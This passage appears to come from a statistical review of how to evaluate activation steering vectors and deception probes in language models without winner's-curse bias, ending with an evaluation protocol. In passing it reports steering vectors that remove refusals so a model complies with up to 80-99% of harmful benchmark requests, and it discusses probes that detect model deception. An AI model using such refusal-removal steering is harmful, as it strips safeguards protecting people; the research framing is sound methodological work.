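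| StrongREJECT | 6.6 points | 1.1 points |

In both cases the winner stayed ahead of the average, but it lost most of its lead in one and about half in the other. Some of the loss may reflect a real difference between the benchmarks, and there are only two comparisons. A direct test would choose the prompt set on half of one benchmark, score it on the other half, and repeat this over many random splits. It would also let the researcher write new prompt sets in response to earlier scores, which random draws do not imitate.

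Most of the winning set's lead will be luck if the candidate sets are about equally good and the researcher reuses a hundred or so evaluation prompts, but most of it may be real if the sets differ as much as the seven prompt types or the system prompts described earlier sometimes do.

### Layers, strengths and evaluation prompts

The same argument applies to the other settings of a steering vector. Ten layers and five strengths give 50 combinations for one prompt set and 1,000 for 20 sets. If all were equally good, with a true success rate of 0.30 and independent errors on 100 prompts, the best score would average 0.40 for 50 combinations and 0.45 for 1,000. Neighbouring layers and strengths usually steer in similar ways, so their errors are strongly correlated and the best score overstates success by less than this. But a comparison is still unfair if one method gets 50 attempts and the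 other gets one.

Zhuang and colleagues chose their threshold for repeatable moments of reflection from at most ten values, using the same problems on which they reported results. If every threshold had been only as good as a random choice of moments (0.425), then by the formula the best of ten would have averaged about 0.46. They reported 0.496, so luck in choosing the threshold could explain part of the gain but probably not all of it.

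Choosing evaluation prompts is a different problem, because it changes what the score measures. If a researcher drops every prompt on which steering fails, the score will be inflated, and it will be just as inflated on fresh prompts filtered by the same rule.

Choosing prompts using only the unsteered model's replies can still overstate steering success. Suppose the model shows a behaviour at random in 20% of its replies to every prompt. The researcher generates one unsteered reply per prompt and keeps only the prompts where the behaviour was absent, which makes the measured unsteered rate zero. If the steering vector has no effect, the behaviour will still appear in about 20% of the steered replies, which looks like a 20-point increase. A second unsteered reply to each kept prompt would reveal the error, because the behaviour would appear in about 20% of those replies too.

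### Counting any strength as success

The steerability scores of Bodin and colleagues count a change of response at any tested strength, as long as the text is not garbled. They tested 12 strengths on harmful requests and eight on harmless ones. If an ineffective vector had a 2% chance of a false success at each strength, and the chances were independent, its success rate over 12 strengths would be

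1 − 0.98¹² = 21.5%.

Replies at neighbouring strengths resemble each other, so the true figure should be lower. The paper's control, a random direction, roughly indicates its size on Tülu. At each of the six strengths listed for HarmBench, the model complied with 4% or 5% of requests, compared with 3% when unsteered. Under the any-strength rule, the random direction flipped 11.7% of the refusals across the two harmful benchmarks. On the two benchmarks of harmless requests that look harmful, it turned about 36% of the replies into refusals. Some of these flips may be judging errors, and others may be real changes on requests the model was already close to refusing or accepting, but neither kind is evidence that a vector represents refusal.

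The rule also gives a much higher figure than a user could get with one fixed strength. Subtracting the vector from WildGuardMix, one of the datasets in Tülu's training, flipped 99% of the harmful requests at one strength or another. At a strength of 6, the model complied with 80% of HarmBench requests. At 8, it complied with 88%, but 18% of its replies had degenerated. Reaching 99% would require choosing the strength for each request after seeing the replies.

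The any-strength rule also shrinks the differences between prompt sets. At a strength of 6, the vector from PKU-SafeRLHF, another safety dataset, produced compliance on 48% of HarmBench requests, 32 points less than the WildGuardMix vector. Under the any-strength rule, the gap across both harmful benchmarks was 13 points.

Testing on new prompts does not correct this overstatement, because the rule picks the best strength again for each prompt. A researcher could fix one strength beforehand, or apply the same rule to random directions and report how much better the vector does than they do.

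### The best deception probe for each dataset

Probes raise the same question. Natarajan and colleagues compared three ways to choose a deception probe for ten test datasets:

| Probe | Mean AUROC | Gain over the standard probe |
|---|---|---|
| Standard pair of system prompts | 0.689 | |
| One probe, chosen on separate validation examples | 0.721 | 0.032 |
| The best probe for each dataset, chosen on that dataset | 0.797 | 0.108 |

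The gain of 0.032 is free of the winner's curse because the researchers never reused the validation examples for testing. For the gain of 0.108, they ran every probe for a specific type of deception on each dataset and reported the highest score. The difference of 0.076 could reflect matching the probe to the type of deception, luck, or both.

They note that on each of the ten datasets, at least one of the 16 probes specialised for types of deception beat the standard probe. This is weak evidence, because with 16 probes to choose from, one could easily beat the standard probe by chance. If all 17 probes were equally good and the datasets independent, the standard probe would have a 1 in 17 chance of coming first on each dataset, and a chance of about 55% of being beaten on all ten.

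One of the datasets has 74 honest and 127 deceptive examples, so an AUROC near 0.65 has a standard error of about 0.04. If the 16 specialised probes were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest AUROC among them would be about 0.07 too high, nearly enough to explain the whole gain.

But some probes were better than others. Natarajan and colleagues split each dataset in half at random and picked the probe that did best on one half. That probe also came first on the other half in 45% of cases, against 6% expected by chance, and in the top three in 67%. The average rank correlation between the halves was 0.69. If we treat this as a reliability and correct it because each half has only half the data, the reliability for the full dataset is h² ≈ 0.82. The winner's-curse formula, rewritten as e κ_K √(1 − h²), then gives an overstatement of about 0.03, or 0.02 if the errors correlate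 at 0.5.

Luck therefore probably accounts for about a third of the 0.076 gain. The estimate is rough because the rank correlation varied widely between datasets, for example from 0.20 on one to 0.99 on another, and one dataset had only 54 examples. Some individual gains are far too large to be luck, such as the rise in AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697 on the lies about known facts.

Matching does not account for all of the remaining 0.05 or so either. The researchers chose the single probe using 50 examples from each of three datasets, so it may not have been the best one for the other seven datasets. On one of the three, the standard probe already scored 0.984, so good probes could hardly differ in score. A single probe chosen on more representative examples might have scored above 0.721.

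A user who wants the full gain also has to know which probe to use. They need either labelled examples from the intended setting or a reliable way to choose the probe from the name of the deception type. In the synthetic tests described earlier, choosing by name found one of the top three probes only half the time.

### A screen for evaluation prompts

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* measures how steering one behaviour changes 66 others. To pass the screen described earlier, a set of evaluation prompts had to show an intended effect at least 1.5 times the largest side effect in a dry run.

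This screen can bias some of the paper's results upward and others downward. It favours prompts on which steering works, so it can make the intended effects look larger than they would on prompts chosen without the screen. The counts of steerable behaviours (52, 52 and 47 out of 67 in the three models) may be too high for the same reason. For two of the models, the researchers also chose the layer by how strongly steering changed the intended behaviour.

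Side effects, on the other hand, may look too small. Suppose steering has an intended effect of 0.9 on two prompt sets, with largest side effects of 0.5 and 0.7. The ratios of intended effect to largest side effect are 1.8 and 1.3, so only the first set passes the screen, and the reported side effect is 0.5 instead of the average of 0.6. The winner's curse makes the screen stricter still, because the largest of 66 noisy side effects is usually an overestimate. The screen is therefore more likely to have lowered than raised the paper's figure of 33% to 50% for how many of the tested pairs of behaviours affect each other.

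The researchers say that they never looked at the reported side effects when designing or choosing prompts. This prevents luck in the final measurements from influencing the choice, but it does not prevent bias from real differences between prompt sets, which would appear in both the dry run and the main experiment. The researchers defend the check on the intended effect by arguing that a behaviour can be measured only where it can appear. That is reasonable, but the results then apply to prompts where the behaviour can appear.

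For its headline results on forecasting side effects, the paper used a different filter, keeping only behaviours that a probe could recognise reliably in unsteered text. The correlation between forecast and measured side effects was 0.27 to 0.39 for those behaviours and 0.16 to 0.30 for all 67. The researchers fixed the filter before making any forecasts, so the higher correlations reflect an easier group of behaviours rather than a winner's curse.

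### Averages that are too low

Choosing what to test next based on earlier results can also make scores too low. In *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, Nie, Tian and colleagues (2018) prove that when a procedure collects more data on options that have done well so far, the average result for each option is, in expectation, at or below its true value. A researcher might collect data this way by testing promising prompt sets on more evaluation prompts.

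A prompt set that scores well early by luck gets more tests, which pull its average back towards its true value, but one that scores badly early by luck gets few or no further tests, so its average stays too low.

The proof needs two conditions. First, other things being equal, a higher average must never make an option less likely to be tested again. Second, if the procedure does not pick an option, that option's results must not affect which of the others it picks. The second condition is unnecessary when there are only two options. The bias is zero only if the number of tests an option receives does not depend on its own results.

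This can occur in the same data as the winner's curse, although the two seem to contradict each other. The following example adapts a three-test example from Nie and colleagues to steering. A researcher tests each of two prompt sets on one evaluation prompt, then tests whichever set did better on a third prompt, choosing set 1 if they tie. If both sets have a true success rate of 0.30, the expected results are as follows.

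| | Set 1 | Set 2 | Whichever set scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Expected average score | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.44 |

Each set's score is too low on average across all possible outcomes. The last column uses the score of whichever set scored higher in each outcome, and that score is too high on average. Nie and colleagues draw the same distinction when they attribute the winner's curse to selective reporting, not to adaptive data collection.

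Testing the leader again even reduces the winner's curse here. If the third prompt had always gone to set 1, the higher of the two scores would have averaged 0.51 instead of 0.44.

Whether a steering study overstates or understates success therefore depends on which number the researcher reports. If the researcher tests 20 prompt sets briefly and continues only with the promising ones, the average over all 20 will tend to understate how well such sets work, while the best set's score will tend to overstate how well that set works. If the researcher instead reruns only the disappointing evaluations, even the average over all the sets is too high, because the extra tests average out bad luck but leave lucky scores unchanged.

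## Measuring success after selection

Testing a chosen steering vector on new prompts gives an unbiased estimate of its success rate, but setting those prompts aside leaves fewer for everything else. Statisticians have therefore developed ways to correct the top candidate's score or reuse the same data safely. Even with an accurate score, a separate control is needed to test whether an unrelated vector would have done as well.

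### Three sets of prompts

The researcher divides the prompts into three parts: elicitation prompts for producing the candidate vectors, selection prompts for choosing which vector, layer and strength to keep, and final evaluation prompts for scoring only the winner. Because the final prompts play no part in the selection, the reported score avoids the winner's curse, the upward bias that comes from picking the highest of many noisy scores and reporting it.

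Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, applied such a split to seven behaviours in four models. Sycophancy had 900 elicitation, 300 selection and 300 final prompts, while corrigibility had only 204, 68 and 68. Raj chose each strength for its effect on behaviour and limited how much accuracy the model could lose on three tests of general ability. Raj made no further changes after that, even if the final results were poor.

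The gains on selection prompts and final prompts had a rank correlation of 0.945, so the settings ranked in nearly the same order on both. This doesn't measure the winner's curse, because the correlation would be perfect even if every final gain were five points lower than the selection gain. The average drop from selection gain to final gain would be more informative.

Raj also checked how many settings kept both their gain and their accuracy on fresh questions. The share was 37.5% when the limit on accuracy loss was 1 percentage point, 72.7% at 3 points and 76.8% at 5. Noise could explain much of the drop at 1 point. To pass, a setting needed the lower end of a 95% interval for its accuracy change to stay within the limit on all three tests. Suppose steering leaves average accuracy unchanged but changes whether the model is right on 5% of questions. With 1,500 questions, the lower end lies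 about 1.1 points below the measured change, so such a vector would fail the 1-point limit on a given test more than half the time but almost never fail the 3-point limit.

Splitting also makes the choice less reliable, because it leaves fewer prompts for comparing the vectors. Suppose two vectors have true success rates of 0.30 and 0.35. With 200 prompts for each and independent errors, the worse vector scores higher 14% of the time, and with 100 prompts it does so 22% of the time. If the researcher sees a disappointing final score, revises the prompt set and tests on the same final prompts again, those prompts have become selection prompts and the split no longer works.

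Splitting the prompts also fails if prompts from one template end up in different parts, because a vector then scores better on the final prompts for fitting that template's peculiar wording, which won't help on new templates. As in the split-half check, all prompts from one template have to stay in the same part, and so do prompts that share a question or a scenario.

### Nested cross-validation

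When there are too few prompts to split into three parts, the researcher can use nested cross-validation, which includes each prompt in the final test once. The researcher divides the prompts into, say, five folds and sets one aside, uses cross-validation within the other four to choose the vector and its settings, and then scores the chosen vector on the fold set aside. The researcher repeats this for each fold and averages the five scores. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) recommends the method for small datasets and cites evidence that it considerably reduces the bias from tuning and testing on the same data.

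*RobustModelMaker* (2026) stresses that every decision must use only the training part of each fold. For steering, these decisions include filtering pairs and choosing a layer. This adds considerable computation. With 400 prompts and ten candidates, the inner rounds need 16,000 steered replies, because each candidate is tested on 320 prompts in each of the five rounds.

The five rounds may also choose five different vectors. The average score then measures the researcher's procedure, and the final vector, computed from all 400 prompts, is not tested itself. Error bars are hard to estimate too, because the rounds share most of their training prompts. *Cross-validation* (2021) proposes a method for better confidence intervals, which is confusingly also called nested cross-validation. *Is K-fold cross validation the best model selection method for Machine Learning?* (2024) found that these intervals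 contained the true error more often than ordinary ones, but that in small samples they varied a lot and were too wide.

Tuning does not always inflate scores much. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) compared nested and ordinary cross-validation for probes that detect correct answers. In Qwen2 7B, the AUROC was 0.905 with nesting and 0.910 without it. In GPT-2 Large, it was 0.788 with nesting and 0.761 without it. But the ordinary runs fixed the number of dimensions, so the comparison doesn't show how much choosing the best-scoring number of dimensions would have inflated the result.

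### Correcting the winner's score

Shrinkage needs no extra prompts. It moves each score towards the average of all the candidates, by an amount that depends on how noisy the scores are. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, give the formula for candidate k as

corrected score = α_k × score + (1 − α_k) × average, where α_k = s² / (s² + e_k²).

As before, s is the spread of the true success rates and e_k is the error in the score. In the earlier example of 20 prompt sets with an average of 0.30, α is 0.54. Shrinkage therefore reduces the winning score from 0.43 to 0.37, which is the winner's true rate on average.

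The researcher has to estimate s from the scores, which works poorly with only a few candidates. Shrinkage also assumes that the true rates come from one common distribution, so it pulls down a vector with an exceptionally high true rate too far. It also requires the scores of every candidate, including the ones the researcher tried briefly and forgot.

Selective inference instead finds the true rates consistent with the winning score, given that it had to beat the runner-up. If the errors are normal and independent, the winner's score follows a normal distribution cut off below the runner-up's score. The corrected estimate is the true rate for which the observed score would be the median of that distribution.

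If the winner scores 0.43 and the runner-up 0.38, with a standard error of 0.046, the corrected estimate of the winner's score is 0.42. If the runner-up scores 0.42 instead, the estimate falls to 0.29, because such a narrow win does little to rule out luck as a reason for the winner's high score. When the scores are nearly tied, the confidence interval can become infinitely wide. A hybrid method limits the width by combining this interval with a cautious one that covers all the candidates at once. Both methods require a selection rule that the researcher can write down exactly, so neither can be used if the researcher rewrites prompts by feel after each result.

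Berman and colleagues compared these corrections in simulated marketing experiments, and none was best in every case. Cross-fitting was the least biased method when the options were nearly equal. It selects an option on one half of the data and scores it on the other half, then swaps the halves and averages the two scores. If the halves select different vectors, the average doesn't estimate the score of either one. When one option was far better than the rest, the uncorrected score did best. For yes-or-no outcomes, which are common in steering, the hybrid intervals missed the true value too often in small samples.

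### A holdout that researchers can use repeatedly

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed the reusable holdout for researchers who want to keep testing new ideas on the same data. Their algorithm in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), called Thresholdout, stands between the researcher and the holdout prompts. For each new vector, it works as follows:

1. It computes the vector's success rate on the selection prompts and on the holdout prompts.
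2. If the two rates differ by less than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns only the selection score.
3. Otherwise, it returns the holdout score with random noise added, and deducts one from a budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The researcher therefore learns about the holdout mainly when a vector has overfitted the selection prompts, and even then only roughly. The guarantee relies on differential privacy, which limits how much any one holdout prompt can affect the answers. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) explains how this property helps keep conclusions valid when an analyst reuses the same data.

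With a budget of B, a noise level of σ and n holdout prompts, replacing one prompt can change the probability of any set of answers by at most a factor of exp(2B/(σn)). If the budget is 10 and the noise level is 0.02, this factor is 1.05 for 20,000 prompts, so no single prompt matters much. It rises to about 500 for 160 prompts, which makes the guarantee practically worthless. The method therefore suits large multiple-choice collections better than a few hundred carefully written prompts.

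### An interval for the whole procedure

The standard error of the final score covers only the luck of the final prompts. If the researcher had drawn different elicitation and selection templates, a different vector might have won. A cluster bootstrap estimates the combined uncertainty:

1. Within each of the three parts, draw templates at random with replacement until there are as many as before. Drawing within parts keeps copies of a template on the same side of the split.
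2. Recompute every candidate vector, repeat the selection, and score the new winner on the redrawn final templates.
3. Repeat this several hundred times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

The interval describes how well the procedure tends to perform, so it can be wider than an interval for the one vector the researcher kept. Computing it requires new steered replies in every repetition, and it is unreliable with only a few templates. Each redrawn set omits more than a third of the templates, which makes its vectors noisier than the original and may lower their success. Bootstrapping the winning selection score is not a valid substitute, because Berman and colleagues show that the ordinary bootstrap fails for the highest of several scores when the candidates are tied.

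In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) ran similar checks on circuits, which are sets of a model's connections that supposedly carry out a task. They resampled the inputs 100 times and repeated the whole search for a circuit each time. On average, two of the resulting circuits shared 56% of the connections found in either. Changing the method could reduce the overlap further. In one case the overlap with a typical circuit was 7%, though these circuits were tiny. One had nine connections, the other had six, and they shared one.

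Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied seven choices on which published studies differ, such as how to disable a connection and how to score a circuit. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 yielded a circuit, and Mahale translated each circuit into a standard statement about how the model works. Pairs of these combinations led to different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the next most common placed it in the late layers. Fixing the scoring metric reduced the disagreement to 59%, while fixing the random sample of prompts made almost no difference.

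Part of this disagreement arose because the circuits differed in size. When the circuits were the same size and the statement did not mention size, the figure was 27%, compared with 38% for random circuits. The study covers one small model, GPT-2, and one task.

Neither study concerns directions. A circuit search keeps or discards each connection by comparing its score with a cut-off, so a tiny change in a score can change the circuit. A difference of means changes gradually, so directions should be more stable when researchers resample prompts, as Braun and colleagues found. But choosing one layer or prompt set out of many is also an all-or-nothing decision, and Mahale's results are a reason to report how much the conclusion depends on that choice.

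### Random directions and shuffled labels

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found apparent brain activity related to the people's emotions. They had run many statistical tests without correcting for how many they ran. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on language models needs the same kind of control, in which researchers run the full analysis where the effect cannot exist and check what results they get.

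One of its examples is a probe for the sentiment of film reviews, trained on the activations of the language model BERT. The probe did better than guessing at every layer, but its accuracy was not distinguishable at any layer from that of probes trained on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. A review's words reveal much of its sentiment, and some of that information survives a pass through random layers. The probe's accuracy was therefore poor evidence that BERT had learned to represent sentiment.

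As controls for steering, the researcher can replace the candidate vectors with random directions, or with vectors computed after randomly swapping the positive and negative labels. According to *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), random directions with the same variation as real activations test whether any typical shift in the activations changes the result, while shuffled labels test whether the fitting method alone produces the effect.

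The controls must go through the same selection as the real vectors. If the researcher picked the best of 20 prompt sets at five strengths, each control run should also pick the best of 20 directions at five strengths and score it on the final prompts. With B control runs, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of control runs that score at least as high) / (B + 1).

With 20 runs, the lowest possible p-value is therefore 0.048. Lu compared the self-judgement and correctness directions with 100 pairs of random directions. Each of the eight transfer tests between mathematics and films gave a p-value of 0.010, the lowest possible with 100 runs.

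A single random direction is a weak control because it may have an effect of its own. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), one random direction lowered the measured outcome by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and by 7.8 at double that strength. The real direction still differed from it by 18 to 34 points.

Shuffled labels have the opposite problem, because the resulting direction can be very similar to the real one. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) compared a vector meant to reduce sycophancy in Qwen3 14B with three kinds of control direction. It adjusted the strengths so that the vector and the controls all changed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount.

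| Control (320 directions each) | Share with cosine of at least 0.5 to the real vector | Number that steered better |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0% | 0 |
| Random, within the eight main directions of variation | 7.8% | 0 |
| Shuffled labels | 25.3% | 4 |

Four of the 320 directions did better than the real vector, which was enough to fail the strict threshold set in advance. All four had a cosine above 0.80 with the real vector, so they are little evidence that unrelated directions work.

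The similarity arises because shuffling makes the vector shorter and rescaling then restores its length. Let dᵢ be the difference for pair i and u the real vector scaled to length 1. After shuffling n pairs, the part of the new vector along u is typically the root mean square of dᵢ·u, divided by √n. Its whole length is typically the root mean square of ‖dᵢ‖, also divided by √n. The √n cancels, so the typical cosine is

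A = RMS(dᵢ·u) / RMS(‖dᵢ‖).

Using more pairs therefore does not make the control more different from the real vector. In this experiment A was 0.61, close to the measured value of 0.58. The same effect may explain why Yuan and Vlachos's shuffled vector steered as strongly as their real one. Luo and colleagues recommend reporting the cosines next to the p-value. The test can still be valid when the cosines are high, provided the labels within each pair would be interchangeable if the behaviour had no effect. However, high cosines make it harder for the test to distinguish the real vector from the shuffled ones.

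### Choosing a layer without looking at the results

A researcher can avoid some of the winner's curse by making choices that don't depend on steering scores. The separability ranking of Hundia and colleagues, described earlier, uses only the elicitation activations. Steering at the top-ranked layer takes five runs, one for each strength, compared with 110 for a full search over 22 layers. In multiple choice, the top-ranked layer achieved a median of 83% of the best layer's improvement. Trying the top three layers takes 15 runs and raised the median to 97%.

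Both versions still rely partly on outcomes, because the researchers used validation scores to choose the steering strength and to pick among the three layers. The method can also miss a much better layer. For hallucination in Llama 3.1 8B, steering raised the score from 0.36 to 0.48 at the top-ranked layer and to 0.80 at the best one. The ranking may favour layers where a confound such as length is clearest.

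### When the success rate is only a prediction

Splitting the data does not help if the researcher predicts the winner's success with a faulty model instead of measuring it. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) prove this in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, using an example that is easy to adapt to steering.

Suppose success rises in a straight line with steering strength, reaches 100% at nine-tenths of the maximum strength, and then falls to zero at the maximum because the text becomes garbled. The researcher tests strengths spread evenly over the range and fits a straight line through the origin. Its slope is 0.95, so the researcher chooses the maximum strength, where the line predicts 95% success but the true rate is zero.

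A second line fitted to fresh data would have the same slope and the same error. Checking the line's average accuracy doesn't reveal the problem either, because the narrower the drop, the better the line fits overall. Bastani and colleagues show that even a model of the right form can mislead in this way if the fitting method pulls uncertain estimates towards zero. They also simulated assigning refugees to cities, with job prospects arranged so that no assignment could raise average employment, and standard predictive models still estimated gains of about 60%.

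The remedy for steering is to apply the chosen vector while the model answers the final prompts, then score the replies. A judge's mistakes will recur on fresh prompts, so human reviewers should also check a sample of the replies.

### A protocol for 400 prompts

Suppose a researcher has 40 templates with ten prompts each, and can turn each prompt into a contrastive pair. The researcher plans to compare five ways of wording the instruction, at two strengths each. The table assumes a true success rate of 40%, meaning the steered model shows the behaviour on 40% of prompts.

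| Part | Templates | Prompts | Standard error if prompts are independent | Standard error with a correlation of 0.05 within templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | 16 | 160 | | |
| Selection | 8 | 80 | 0.055 | 0.066 |
| Final evaluation | 16 | 160 | 0.039 | 0.047 |

1. Assign whole templates to the three parts at random.
2. Compute one vector for each wording from the 160 elicitation pairs, and choose its layer by separability on the same pairs.
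3. Score the ten combinations of vector and strength on the 80 selection prompts, and keep the best. If all ten were equally good and their errors independent, its score would be about 8 points too high, so don't report it as the success rate.
4. Write down the vector, layer, strength and scoring rule.
5. Generate one steered and one unsteered reply to each of the 160 final prompts, and score them all.
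6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 twenty times with shuffled labels, swapping all the pairs from a template together, and twenty times with random directions.

For independent prompts, the standard error of the final success rate is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 160) = 0.039. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.05 between prompts from the same template, the variance is 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45 times as large, which raises the standard error to 0.047. The 95% interval then runs from about 0.31 to 0.49. At a correlation of 0.2, the standard error would be 0.065.

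The researcher should also report the change from the unsteered model. If steering adds the behaviour on 30% of the prompts and removes it on 5%, the change is 25 percentage points. Its standard error is 4.2 points if the prompts are independent and 5.1 points with the correlation of 0.05.

Steps 3 and 5 take 960 steered replies, and the forty control runs take another 38,400. A cluster bootstrap with 200 repetitions would add 192,000. That is manageable for multiple choice, where each reply is one letter, but a lot of work for free text, which a judge has to read. Resampling only the final templates would take less work, but it gives an interval for the chosen vector, not for the procedure used to choose it.
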